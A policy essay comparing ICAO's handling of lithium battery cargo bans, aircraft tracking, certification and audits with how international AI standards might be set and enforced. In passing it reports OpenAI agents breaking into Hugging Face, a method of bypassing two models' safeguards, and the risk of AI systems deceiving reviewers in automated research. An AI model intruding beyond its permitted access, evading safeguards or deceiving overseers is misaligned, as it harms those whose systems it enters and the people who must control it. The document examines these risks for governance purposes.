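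ICAO committed itself to less at the start with satellite navigation. It adopted a first package of standards in March 2001 and changed or extended it in eleven further amendments by March 2020, adding specifications for modernised Russian satellites, new ways of correcting the signals and lessons from early installations. The first package came late for pilots already using GPS, but it did not have to be complete, and ICAO published the second within a year.

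## Why single hazards were settled faster

On 22 February 2016 ICAO's Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and the ban took effect 39 days later. Earlier, 20 months after flight MH370 disappeared, the Council had adopted a worldwide rule on tracking aircraft. An AI standards body might be able to move this fast on a few well-defined dangers, even if it were slow on everything else.

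But ICAO finished only part of its work on batteries and tracking quickly. A packaging standard that would let it lift the battery ban and a requirement to track aircraft in distress both ran years late.

### From two cargo fires to a ban

A damaged, faulty or overheated lithium battery can go into thermal runaway, in which one cell heats itself until it burns and sets off the cells around it. On 3 September 2010 a UPS Boeing 747 took off from Dubai with at least three shipments of lithium-ion batteries that nobody had declared as hazardous (Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-44AF (SCD) N571UP, Friday 3 September 2010*). The crew received a fire warning 21 minutes into the flight. Within four minutes the fire had severely damaged the flight controls (the FAA's *Boeing 747-44AF*). Both pilots died. Investigators in the United Arab Emirates concluded "with reasonable certainty"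 that the fire began in cargo containing lithium batteries, but could not establish what set it off (Fox News' *Probe report links lithium battery cargo to 2010 crash of UPS plane* (2013)).

On 28 July 2011 an Asiana 747 freighter caught fire and crashed into the sea off South Korea. Searchers spent two years recovering small parts of the wreckage and never found the flight recorders. Korean investigators placed the fire on or near pallets of dangerous goods but found no physical evidence of its cause, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. ICAO's *Report of the Dangerous Goods Panel Working Group on Energy Storage Devices* (2025) calls the batteries on that flight "implicated but not proven".

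Laboratory tests provided evidence that the wreckage could not, showing that the fire protection in an aircraft's hold could not control a fire in non-rechargeable lithium metal batteries, so ICAO banned those from passenger aircraft first. Later tests showed that densely packed lithium-ion batteries might overwhelm the same systems, according to ICAO's *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2016). In 2015, the aircraft manufacturers' and pilots' associations asked for a ban on lithium-ion batteries too, until there was a safer way to ship them.

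ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel rejected the ban that October by 11 votes to 7. Payload Asia, citing an Associated Press report based on unnamed officials, lists the United States, Russia, China, Brazil and Spain among the ban's supporters. The United Arab Emirates and South Korea, whose investigators had examined the two crashes, voted against it.

The majority had a reasonable case. *Battery Ban Recommended* (Jackman, 2016) recounts that they thought ICAO could make the risk acceptable by limiting the size of shipments and requiring batteries to travel at no more than 30% of full charge. In the FAA's tests, thermal runaway did not spread in most of the cells charged to that level. The majority also argued that a ban would disrupt trade and might tempt shippers to hide their batteries.

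In late January 2016 the Air Navigation Commission recommended the ban anyway. The battery industry's trade association called this "an unprecedented departure from ICAO's procedures". The Council agreed within a month, and the ban took effect on 1 April. ICAO therefore acted quickly only once its senior bodies stopped waiting for the experts to agree.

The Council could also act faster because the ban is in the Technical Instructions, a detailed manual that Annex 18 requires states to follow. The Council can amend this manual without the long procedure for amending an annex. ICAO's *Thirtieth Meeting of the Dangerous Goods Panel* (2026) shows that the panel met in October 2025 and the Council approved most of its changes to the manual on 27 March 2026. A change to Annex 18 from the same meeting still had to go through the Commission's preliminary review and any consultation with states.

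The changes to the manual included new limits on power banks. In January 2025 a fire in an overhead compartment, probably caused by a short circuit in a power bank, destroyed an Air Busan airliner and injured 27 people, according to a working paper for ICAO. Passengers may now carry no more than two power banks and may not recharge them on board. The limits took effect the day the Council approved them, 14 months after the fire (ICAO's *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2026)).

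The 2016 ban looks much slower when measured from the Dubai crash, five years and seven months before it applied. For much of that time the United States could not have acted alone. In 2012 Congress barred US regulators from making battery rules stricter than ICAO's unless batteries had demonstrably started a fire that caused a crash. According to the Associated Press (2016), critics said this was virtually impossible to prove because fire destroys most of the evidence. The law's author wanted to spare shippers from following several sets of rules. But the law made a regulator that could have moved faster wait for ICAO to agree, and a national law that tied AI rules to an international standard could do the same.

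### The packaging standard

Both crashes involved cargo aircraft, but the ban covers only passenger aircraft. Cargo aircraft may still carry lithium-ion batteries at up to 30% charge, or at a higher charge with special approval. ICAO warned that cargo aircraft might carry more batteries after the ban, and that undeclared shipments, like those on the UPS flight, might increase. It asked governments to step up surveillance.

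The Council meant the ban to last only until ICAO had controls that made the shipments acceptably safe, including a packaging standard that ICAO (2016) expected by 2018. SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, set up a committee in March 2016 to write the standard. According to Ferguson and Johnson's *SAE G27 Committee Update* (2024), about 200 people joined, from battery makers and airlines to regulators and test laboratories, though only about 40 could vote. The committee took more than eight years. SAE International's *Performance-Based Package Standard for Lithium-Ion Cylindrical Cells as Cargo on Aircraft* (2024) covers only small cylindrical cells, not the flat cells found in most phones.

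In the test, a laboratory packs the cells as they would travel, heats one from the outside until it goes into thermal runaway, and checks whether flames, fragments, dangerous heat or too much flammable gas escape from the package. Pfund (2024), in *Implementation of the SAE Performance-Based Packaging Standard for Lithium Batteries*, told ICAO's panel that nobody had yet established whether different laboratories would get the same result. The standard also allows such a wide range of heating rates that results could be inconsistent. It does not make clear how to judge a cell that survives the heating but might still fail if overcharged or crushed. Pfund thought the standard could help national authorities decide on individual approvals but was "not suitable for broad application".

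Under ICAO's schedule at the time, the packaging standard would apply from January 2027, almost 11 years after the ban. Forbidding a shipment is much easier than specifying a test that proves it safe. Tests of AI models have the same problem as heating tests on battery cells, because a model that gives no dangerous help in response to one set of prompts may give it in response to another.

### Tracking aircraft after MH370

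Flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing, with 239 people on board. In February 2015 an ICAO conference endorsed a plan for airlines to track aircraft every 15 minutes in normal flight and every minute when in distress. ICAO's staff suggested that the Council could adopt the 15-minute rule that November and that airlines could apply it a year later, according to Aviation Today's *4 updates on improving global flight tracking* (2015).

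The Council kept to the first date, but an advisory group recommended giving airlines until 2018 to apply the rule. It became applicable on 8 November 2018, four years and eight months after the disappearance. The rule covers commercial aircraft above about 27 tonnes with more than 19 seats when they fly over oceans and other remote areas (AIN's *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting* (2015)).

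Most long-haul aircraft already carried suitable equipment. According to 50SkyShades' *ICAO urges delay in compulsory airliner tracking*, the original proposal let crews of the few without it report their position by radio, so no airline would have had to refit an aircraft. The advisory group objected that manual reports could distract pilots and suggested that ICAO consider requiring automatic systems. This practical problem took time to work out, even though the rule was simple.

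Routine tracking narrows a search but may still leave a large area to cover, since an airliner at cruising speed flies more than 200 kilometres in the 15 minutes between reports. Reports every minute would reduce that distance to about 15 kilometres. Under the distress requirement, an aircraft must send these reports without crew action, so its equipment has to detect an emergency automatically.

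ICAO added this requirement to Annex 6 in November 2016, to cover large aircraft that received their first certificate of airworthiness from January 2021. It then moved the date to 2023 because the industry "wasn't ready yet", its communications office told Aviation Week (*ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate*). After the pandemic, ICAO moved the date again, to cover aircraft first certified from January 2024, and gave airlines until 1 January 2025 to install the equipment. Five days before that deadline, ICAO's *Status of Contracting States' Implementation of Standards* (2024) reported that some manufacturers would miss it because equipment certification was running late. Some governments were already preparing exemptions.

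The final deadline came almost 11 years after MH370 disappeared, and the rule did not apply to existing aircraft. The Boeing 777 that flew as MH370 dated from 2002, so the rule would not cover it if it were still flying.

### Which conditions made the difference

The quick decisions on batteries and tracking seem to have had five things in common: a visible accident, a physical cause, a remedy that ICAO could write down, few parties that had to change, and a modest cost. The table shows whether these conditions also held in the slower parts of the same two cases. Times in the last row are measured from the Dubai crash for batteries and from the loss of MH370 for tracking.

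| Condition | Battery ban | Packaging standard | Routine tracking | Distress tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible accident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical cause | Shown in tests, less certain from wreckage | Shown in tests | Unknown | Unknown |
| Remedy ready to write down | Yes | No, someone had to invent a test | Yes | Result clear, equipment not ready |
| Few parties to change | Airlines few, shippers many | Many | Airlines on remote routes | A few manufacturers |
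| Modest cost | Disputed | Unclear | Yes, for most | Limited to new aircraft |
| Years from accident to application | 5.6 | 16.3 (planned) | 4.7 | 10.8 |

The accidents cannot explain why one part of each case was quick and the other slow, because both parts followed the same accidents. They put the subject on ICAO's agenda, though not automatically. Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and searchers needed almost two years to find the main wreckage. Yet ICAO still had no worldwide tracking standard when MH370 disappeared nearly five years after the crash. The United States later cited both accidents as reasons for distress tracking in a paper for ICAO.

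ICAO could also act without knowing what had caused an accident. When the Council adopted the tracking rule, nobody could say why MH370 had disappeared, but it was enough to know that the airline and air traffic controllers had lost track of the aircraft. For batteries, fire tests showed what could happen in a cargo hold, even though investigators could not say exactly how either fire had started.

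The number of parties also matters less than it seems. Distress tracking depended mainly on a few manufacturers and was still delayed by four years. The power bank limits apply to every passenger, but airlines can announce them and cabin crew can enforce them.

Whether a remedy already existed explains much more of the difference in speed. Airlines could stop loading batteries without any new equipment, and most long-haul aircraft could already report their positions. The packaging standard and distress tracking both depended on something that did not yet exist when ICAO asked for it.

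A ready remedy is not always enough. ICAO took a long time to require ground proximity warnings on older aircraft even though the equipment worked, probably because refitting was too expensive. The battery ban was easier to accept because shippers could still send batteries on cargo aircraft. Two successes, each with a part that took longer, are not much evidence for a general rule, but they suggest that the remedy and its cost matter most.

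### Agreeing on acts without a definition

Governments disagree about what counts as safe or advanced AI, but they may not have to settle such questions before they act. In the Microsoft collection, Morse gives the example of the 13 agreements against specific kinds of terrorism. She argues that waiting for a shared definition of terrorism would have significantly delayed action.

One of these treaties, the Hague Convention of 1970, came out of ICAO's own work. It requires a state that finds a hijacker on its territory to extradite the person or submit the case for prosecution. Governments could agree to this without deciding whether a particular hijacker was a terrorist or a freedom fighter. Governments could similarly require AI developers to report the theft of a frontier model without agreeing on how dangerous the model is.

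Dealing with one act at a time made agreement possible, but states still took about four decades to conclude the 13 agreements. The comparison with AI is also limited because anyone can recognise a hijacking, while a model's dangerous ability may stay hidden until someone tests for it or uses it. A rule about abilities needs a reliable measurement before anyone can apply it. Morse's example therefore supports rules about AI incidents better than it supports her own suggestion of starting with biological weapons.

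### Four AI problems in order of tractability

Four AI issues differ a lot in how well they meet ICAO's conditions: incident reporting, help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and the loss of human oversight in automated AI research. The order below reflects a judgement about how soon states could agree on a useful rule, not about which danger is worst.

**Incident reporting** comes first. It is more a remedy than a hazard. Governments could write the rule now as a list of events, a deadline and a recipient. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and reporting would mostly take staff time and cause some embarrassment. There has also been a visible accident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Investigators can establish whether a break-in happened much more easily than they can predict one. Deciding which events are serious enough to report is harder.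 OpenAI proposed common severity levels in September, which suggests that the companies do not yet share a scale. Secrecy would remain a problem, as it is with undeclared batteries. Hugging Face could see the break-in, but nobody outside a company sees a dangerous act that its staff catch during internal testing.

Help with biological weapons is the AI hazard with the widest agreement on what to prevent, but measuring it is harder. Testers can ask a model technical questions and have experts score the answers, which is quick but shows only what the model knows. They can also give laboratory tasks to novices, some with the model's help and some without. This comes closer to measuring the danger, but it is slow enough that newer models may be on sale before the trial ends. Results from novices are also weak evidence of how much the model would help a trained biologist.

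A partial remedy is for developers to block dangerous requests and give fuller access to laboratories they have checked, much as shippers can still send batteries on cargo aircraft. Legitimate users then lose fairly little. But the American export controls of June 2026 followed a reported method of bypassing two models' safeguards, so a rule that only required safeguards to exist would be too weak. The remedy is weaker still for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

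**The discovery of software flaws** is the easiest of these abilities to measure. A tester gives the model a program and checks whether the attack it writes works. Deciding what to do with the result is harder. Defenders use the same ability to find and repair flaws, so a ban could leave software less secure. Many governments also use undisclosed flaws for spying and would be reluctant to give up that advantage. A narrower rule might be possible, requiring developers to give software makers early access to a powerful new model so that the makers can repair the flaws it finds. Even then, the repairs would protect only people who installed them. Although testers can measure this hazard better than biological weapons, it ranks below them because states have less of a common interest in a remedy.

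**Loss of human oversight in automated AI research** meets the fewest conditions. The danger is that AI systems do so much of the work on their successors that people can no longer check it or stop it when something goes wrong. A company can count the code changes or experiments nobody reviewed, but that count does not show whether its staff would notice if a system deceived them. A reviewer who approves everything may also provide no oversight. The standards OpenAI proposed in September would be useful, but they would measure people's involvement without showing whether people are in control.

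Like the distress tracking requirement, a standard on oversight would have a clear goal but no proven equipment, because methods of controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' abilities. It would also be the most burdensome of the four, because human review slows the work on which the leading companies compete most directly.

### When there may be no second attempt

The most serious objection to using these cases as a model is that ICAO acted only after people had died or a fire had destroyed an aircraft. Waiting that long is tolerable in aviation, where an accident kills at most a few hundred people and investigators can learn from it. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone wrote a rule, and if people lost control of a powerful AI system, they might not be able to write one afterward.

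ICAO adopted the battery ban before a battery shipment had brought down a passenger jet. Its working group listed three major accidents in which lithium batteries were a proven or possible cause, all involving cargo aircraft. Fire tests helped ICAO judge from these accidents what a battery fire could do to a passenger jet. An AI body could likewise follow up the Hugging Face break-in by testing what similar agents could do to a hospital network or a power grid.

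A majority of the expert panel voted against the ban even after the fire tests, more than five years after the UPS pilots died. An AI body that deliberated this way over each new warning could act far too late. To avoid that, its members would have to decide in advance which test results to treat like an accident. They could agree, for instance, that if a model helped novices complete a defined set of laboratory steps, its developer would have to withhold that help from the public at once, without a new vote. This would remove one source of delay, but it would require a biological test that works equally reliably in different laboratories. The battery committee had not shown that its own test could do this after eight years.

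Where no such test exists, members could copy the temporary ban and restrict a dangerous use until someone shows how to make it safe. This is most realistic when the restriction is narrow. For example, a developer can block detailed help with pathogens and still sell the model for other uses. Automated AI research can't be restricted as narrowly, because the risk comes from how much of the work a company hands over to AI. A temporary ban would have to stop or slow much of that company's research, and none of ICAO's quick decisions imposed that kind of burden on an industry.

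## How far ICAO depends on American and European regulators

ICAO introduced its battery ban quickly, but it cannot fine airlines and relies on national regulators to enforce the ban. American and European regulators matter most, because they control access to airports that airlines want to use and certify most of the world's airliners. They also write some of the rules that ICAO later adopts. ICAO depends on them most for punishing states that fall short of its standards and least for drafting those standards, where other states also have real influence.

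### Drafting: long flights on two engines

From 1953 the United States kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, calculated at the aircraft's speed with one engine stopped. Jet engines later proved far more reliable than the piston engines of the 1950s. By the early 1980s the rule forced twin jets to take long detours over oceans, or left those routes to aircraft with three or four engines. Outside the United States, some airlines already flew twin jets up to 90 minutes from an airport.

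The FAA began approving flights up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985, and up to 180 minutes in 1988. For the 120-minute limit, the type of aircraft and engine needed a record of no more than about one engine shutdown per 20,000 hours of running. The 180-minute limit required no more than about one per 50,000 hours. Airlines also needed special maintenance and crew procedures. The FAA could therefore relax the rule in steps as evidence came in.

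ICAO was studying the same question and added general provisions to Annex 6 in the mid-1980s. In January 2007 the FAA turned its guidance into a regulation, which allowed for flights beyond 180 minutes and also covered passenger aircraft with more than two engines. ICAO's comparable Standards applied from November 2012, almost six years later. They followed the American approach but let each state set the flying time beyond which an airline needs special approval.

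The FAA could lead because Boeing built many of the aircraft and American airlines flew them, which gave the agency both the failure data and a reason to study them. It had similar advantages with collision avoidance. Other governments could copy the FAA's guidance as soon as it appeared, without waiting for ICAO, but they had less influence over its content.

ICAO also influences American regulators. It required forward-looking terrain warnings before the FAA did. After ICAO adopted a standard on aircraft engine emissions, the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote it into American rules, according to the ICAO chapter by David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz in Microsoft's collection.

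### Certification and the 737 MAX

Before a new type of airliner carries passengers, the regulator in the country responsible for its design examines the calculations and test flights and issues a type certificate. The country where an airline registers its aircraft must still certify each one as airworthy, but very few countries could repeat the design review. When a Kenyan airline buys a new Boeing, Kenya's regulator starts from the FAA's certificate and may check a few points itself. Annex 8 requires the design country to pass on what it later learns about the aircraft's safety.

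The United States and the European Union also rely on each other. Their mutual recognition agreement allows each to accept the other's approvals without repeating them. The agreement describes their rules and procedures as "sufficiently compatible to permit reciprocal acceptance of approvals".

The system depends on trust in the design country's regulator, and that trust failed in March 2019. Boeing 737 MAX planes had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. China grounded the plane on 11 March, the same day the FAA told other authorities that it still considered the 737 MAX airworthy. The EU and Britain grounded it on 12 March, and the FAA did so on 13 March, after most of the world had already acted.

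ICAO made none of these decisions, because individual states decide whether to ground an aircraft. Heffernan and Schwartz cite the 737 MAX as an example of how little ICAO can do about an urgent safety problem.

That October, a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported that the FAA had not fully understood the software. The agency had received information about it in fragments. Boeing's employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, so countries that relied on the FAA were also relying on Boeing. Afterwards, other authorities did more checking of their own. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and the EU did so in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

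China and the EU could ground the 737 MAX before the FAA did because they controlled their own airspace and had engineers who could judge the aircraft's safety for themselves. Smaller countries could then follow them. The MAX case is a strong argument against relying on a single authority, but a weaker one against relying on foreign authorities in general, because most countries will never have enough engineers to do without them.

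### Audits without sanctions

ICAO's main tool against weak regulators is an audit programme that dates from 1999. Auditors check whether a state has the laws, inspectors and technical staff to oversee aviation, and score it on the share of audit questions it meets. ICAO reported on 23 July 2026 that the world average reached 69% in 2025. The average in its *USOAP Report 2022-2024* was 68.67%, so the score has barely moved. States are weakest at resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections.

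Accident investigation scored only 56.05% in 2022–2024. The Chicago Convention has required states to investigate serious accidents to foreign aircraft since the 1940s, but many still lack the people or procedures to do it well. This is a warning for AI, where incident reporting may be the easiest rule to agree on but could still be hard for states to carry out.

The audits are also infrequent. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, reports 20 audit activities and seven postponements in 2025. At that rate, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach all 193 states, even if each activity covered a different one. Serkan Simitcioglu, who now runs the programme, sees a need to explore an age limit for audit results. ICAO recorded 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985, which suggests auditors are finding problems faster than states fix them.

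ICAO has little power over a state that delays an audit or does badly in one. In October 2025 ICAO's Assembly could only urge states to accept audits as scheduled. The Assembly can suspend a state's vote, but only after the Council has ruled against that state in a formal dispute, and governments rarely bring such disputes. A low audit score has serious consequences only if another government acts on it.

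### The American ratings and the European ban

The FAA was assessing other countries' regulators before ICAO's audit programme existed. It established its procedures in August 1992 and began publishing ratings in September 1994, according to the Federal Register. It assesses any country whose airlines fly to the United States, want to fly there, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the agency uses ICAO's eight elements of safety oversight to judge a country's ability to oversee its airlines. Countries that meet ICAO's standards are rated Category 1, and the rest are rated Category 2.

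The EU instead publishes a list of airlines it has banned or restricted. It can ban a single airline or every airline a country certifies. After the June 2026 update, 154 airlines were banned, 126 of them from 16 countries whose regulators the EU considered too weak (Le360's *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns*). A committee of member states gives its opinion on each change by qualified majority, though EUbusiness reports that every decision so far has had unanimous support.

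An airline banned in Europe can also lose customers on other routes. In a survey cited in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8% of Europeans said they would still book a flight on a listed airline.

The same update lifted the EU's ban on all airlines from Kyrgyzstan, in recognition of 20 years of progress. The country had already improved its audit by satisfying ICAO on its significant safety concern, but the EU required more before it would let Kyrgyz airlines fly to Europe.

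The main reason to call the dependence mutual is that both systems use ICAO's standards as their test. ICAO has no penalties of its own, but without its standards the United States and the EU would be punishing foreign governments for breaking American and European rules, and those governments would have much better grounds to object.

### Mexico's downgrade

The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021 and downgraded the country to Category 2 on 25 May 2021. It reported that Mexico did not meet ICAO's minimum standards in several areas, but its announcement did not list them (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021)).

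When Mexico's regulator fell below the minimum standard, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any. American airlines could no longer sell tickets under their own names on Mexican-operated flights. A complete ban would have stranded passengers and hurt American businesses. A milder penalty is also a more believable threat, because the United States can impose it with less harm to itself.

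The restrictions were still expensive. Aeromexico had new aircraft that it could not fly to the United States, and Volaris had to freeze planned routes. Diana Olivares, the head of Mexico's air transport chamber, said the country's airlines lost more than $1 billion, according to Skift (2023). An earlier Mexican study estimated the loss at about $450 million. The larger figure comes from an airline representative, but even the smaller loss was reason enough to want the rating back.

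Mexico had to show the FAA that it had improved before it could regain its Category 1 rating. The FAA sent experts several times under technical assistance agreements and kept checking the results. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety* reported that Mexico had just failed the FAA's seventh review and that Category 1 was still months away. The FAA restored the rating on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023)).

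Trager and colleagues want jurisdictional certification for AI to work roughly this way. In Mexico's case, though, one foreign government made the assessment, imposed the penalty and decided when to lift it.

American airlines also gained from the restrictions. AirInsight reported that they were increasing their market share while Mexican airlines could not expand. That does not show that the FAA acted on their behalf, and the restrictions hurt some American airlines. Delta, for example, had a joint venture with Aeromexico and could no longer sell seats on its partner's flights under its own name.

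But the United States has also used aviation permissions against Mexico for openly commercial reasons. After Mexico forced American cargo airlines out of Mexico City's main airport, the US Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-7-12* (2025) argued that Delta and Aeromexico could not keep antitrust immunity for their joint venture. The order did not concern safety ratings, but the FAA belongs to the same department, and a foreign government may doubt that commercial pressure and safety pressure will always stay separate.

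### When the leaders disagree with ICAO

The EU tried to enforce its own emissions rule on other countries' airlines. Its Emissions Trading System requires airlines to hand in an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted on covered flights. In 2012 the EU planned to include flights to and from other continents. According to an industry letter published by Avionews, foreign governments retaliated, putting billions of euros of European aircraft sales at risk, and the US Congress prohibited American airlines from taking part. The EU backed down and exempted long-haul flights to give ICAO time to find a global solution.

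ICAO's members approved the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) in 2016. Airlines buy credits to compensate for emissions above a baseline, a much lighter burden than paying for every tonne. Participation is voluntary until the end of 2026, and China and Russia refused to commit to this phase. Heffernan and Schwartz call the scheme an uneasy compromise. The EU's threat probably got ICAO to act sooner, but the EU did not get the rule it wanted.

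EU law required the European Commission to decide by 1 July 2026 whether ICAO had strengthened the scheme enough. The Commission concluded that ICAO had not "yet" done so, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. On 17 July, the Commission proposed extending the European system to flights leaving for destinations within 5,000 km of Frankfurt, starting in 2029.

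ICAO objected the same day, warning that the proposal "would undermine the only globally harmonized measure" on aviation's carbon emissions and could charge airlines twice (ICAO, 2026). It could do little more than encourage states to keep supporting its own scheme. By contrast, the SASHA Coalition, which campaigns for clean aviation, objected in *EU ETS proposal* that most emissions would remain unpriced.

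The European Parliament and the Council of the EU could still amend the proposal, and member states would have until the end of 2028 to put it into national law (Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026)). The long-haul exemption was due to expire at the end of 2026, and airlines warned that the system would then cover all the exempted flights unless the EU acted in time.

A 5,000 km circle around Frankfurt includes much of the Middle East but not the United States or China. Whatever the Commission's reasons, the limit lets the EU avoid a second dispute with the two governments best able to retaliate. A lead regulator has a lot of influence over smaller countries but much less over another lead regulator.

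### Who could lead on AI

A lead regulator for AI would need the expertise to write and run tests. It would also need to have something that other countries or their developers cannot easily do without. None of the four most likely candidates has everything the FAA has in aviation.

| Candidate | What it could withhold | Main weakness as a leader |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its frontier models, cloud services and AI chips, and access to its market | No agreed international standard to enforce, and partners who fear being cut off |
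| European Union | Access to a large, rich market | Depends on American models, so a ban would also hurt European firms |
| Britain | Access to a much smaller market | Expert testers but little power to punish |
| China | Access to its market, and its future models and hardware | Little hold over American developers, who sell almost nothing there |

The United States comes closest to playing the FAA's role for AI. Most of the leading developers are American, so other countries would rely on its certification of frontier models much as they do for Boeing aircraft. It could also withhold chips from a country whose regulator was too weak. But the FAA downgrades countries for failing ICAO's standards, whereas American export controls on AI enforce whatever the US government decides. The 2026 proposals for an American-led coalition would need to add agreed international standards before the coalition's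 penalties resembled Mexico's downgrade rather than the dispute over cargo flights.

The EU has the clearest legal basis for keeping an AI model off its market. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe wherever the developer is based, and lets the Commission fine a developer or order a model withdrawn. Using that power is harder than banning a small Algerian airline, because the airline's passengers can take another one. If the EU banned the best American model, European companies would have to use a weaker one while their competitors abroad kept using the better one. The threat of a ban is believable only if another model is nearly as good, or if the danger is bad enough that Europeans would accept the loss.

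Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has the expertise to draft standards, and other countries could adopt its methods without being pressured to. Its tests could also provide a second opinion. Suppose Kenya's health ministry has to decide whether hospitals may use a new American model that an American body has certified. If that body relied on the developer for its information, as the FAA relied on Boeing, Kenya could not see the weakness in the certificate. A British or European test of the same model might reveal it, provided the testers had their own access to the model and did not just review the American results.

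China could lead a different group of countries, particularly those that already build on its open-weight models. Withholding new models would penalise these countries only slowly, because they could keep using the versions they already have. China's new AI organisation gives it a place to propose standards, but China could put little pressure on American developers to follow them, because those developers have almost no sales there to lose. The United States and China, which have the most computing power, would therefore each have strong influence over their own followers and very little over each other.

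Aviation avoids most of this problem because the United States and the EU enforce the same safety standards and accept many of each other's approvals. Even in aviation, China's approvals are less readily accepted. China certified its C919 airliner in 2022, but in 2025 Europe's regulator still expected to need another three to six years to approve it. If checking a rival's aircraft takes that long, governments are unlikely to accept a rival's certificate for an AI model that may be out of date within a year.

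Rival leaders could also give developers contradictory orders. The American ban on joining the EU's emissions system shows how this might happen. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, fears that the 2026 proposal could leave airlines in "legal gridlock". Similarly, the EU might require an AI developer to hand over a model for testing while the United States forbade the developer to show foreign officials the model's inner workings. The developer would then have to leave Europe or break one of the laws. Common rules on what testers may see would prevent this clash, but the United States and the EU would have to agree on them.

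### Speed against capture and exclusion

A lead regulator can act years before an international body does. The FAA had a procedure for judging foreign regulators seven years before ICAO's audit programme began, and full rules for long flights almost six years before ICAO had comparable Standards. In the Microsoft collection, Morse argues that a fast response to AI is most likely if powerful countries lead it. She adds that whoever moves first will have more influence, because it is easier to shape new norms than to change established ones. By the same reasoning, a leader's mistakes and commercial preferences would be hard to remove later.

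The 737 MAX shows how relying on a lead regulator can go wrong when that regulator depends on the company it regulates. Frontier AI developers know more about their models than any government does, and several want to fund the body that would test them. A lead regulator under their influence would spread a weak test to every country that copied it, faster than a consensus-based body could. A consensus-based body might not notice the weakness either, since few of its members could run the test themselves. The MAX crashes led to a quick worldwide grounding because several capable regulators could act independently. Two or three such regulators for AI would probably protect better against regulatory capture than giving 193 governments a vote.

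Extra regulators would do less for the countries that are left out. Governments whose airlines the EU bans have no vote in Brussels, but they can vote in ICAO's Assembly, comment on draft standards and file a difference. They also know roughly what they must do to get off the list, even if it takes 20 years. A country outside an American-led AI group would have none of this unless the group created it.

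For a rule against a severe and urgent danger, such as a model that gives detailed help with a pathogen, having the rule several years sooner justifies excluding other countries from writing it. The excluded countries would be safer too. The case for excluding them is much weaker for a general licence to sell AI, because a delay does less damage and a lead regulator has more to gain from keeping foreign competitors out. Mexico's airlines lost at least hundreds of millions of dollars under a test based on standards their own government had helped to adopt. A country that lost access to frontier models under rules written entirely in Washington or Brussels would have far more reason to look for another supplier.

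## How quickly AI standards have been written so far

A lead regulator for AI would need a standard to enforce, and several bodies have been writing AI standards since 2017. One text took just over nine months, while others remained unfinished after more than three years. ICAO officially takes two years from proposal to adoption, which is within that range. None of the bodies writing AI standards has yet set a maximum level of dangerous ability for models.

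The table measures time from the event that started each piece of work. These events differ in kind, so only large differences in time mean much.

| Effort | Start | Result | Who had to agree | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Committee formed, 2017 | Published Dec 2023 | National standards bodies worldwide | Whether a company follows its procedures |
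| EN 18286, quality management under the EU's AI Act | Request, May 2023 | Published Jul 2026 | 34 national standards bodies | Whether a company follows procedures the Act requires |
| Other European standards for the AI Act | Request, May 2023 | Unfinished in Oct 2026 | The same 34 bodies | Not yet settled |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | First meeting, Sep 2024 | Published Jul 2025 | 13 independent experts, then the Commission and member states | Documents and deadlines, few limits on risk |
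| ITU recommendation on benchmarking | After Aug 2021 | Published 2025 | ITU members | How a benchmark works |
| Joint tests by national AI institutes | 2024 | Three exercises by Jul 2025 | About ten institutes | Particular models on particular tasks |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard on machine learning | Group formed, 2019 | Still a draft in 2025 | Experts from industry and regulators | Evidence from development |
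| European aviation rules on AI | First roadmap, 2020 | Proposed Nov 2025 | EU aviation regulator, after consultation | Performance within a declared use |

### A management standard for any company

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) formed a joint committee on AI, called SC 42, in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies. An international standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, six years after the committee was formed, though writing it took only part of that time.

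A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 has to set an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside auditor can then certify it. ISO's standards on quality and information security already used this structure, so SC 42 did not have to invent it. The standard does not limit a model's capabilities. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and 17 months later a weakness led the United States to impose export controls on two of its models. The certificate was never meant to rule out weaknesses of that kind.

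The standard has continued to spread. BSI, Britain's national standards body, calls it BS EN ISO/IEC 42001 in *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a label that marks it as a British and European standard too. There is also a German edition, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard on much the same subject.

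### Europe's missed deadlines

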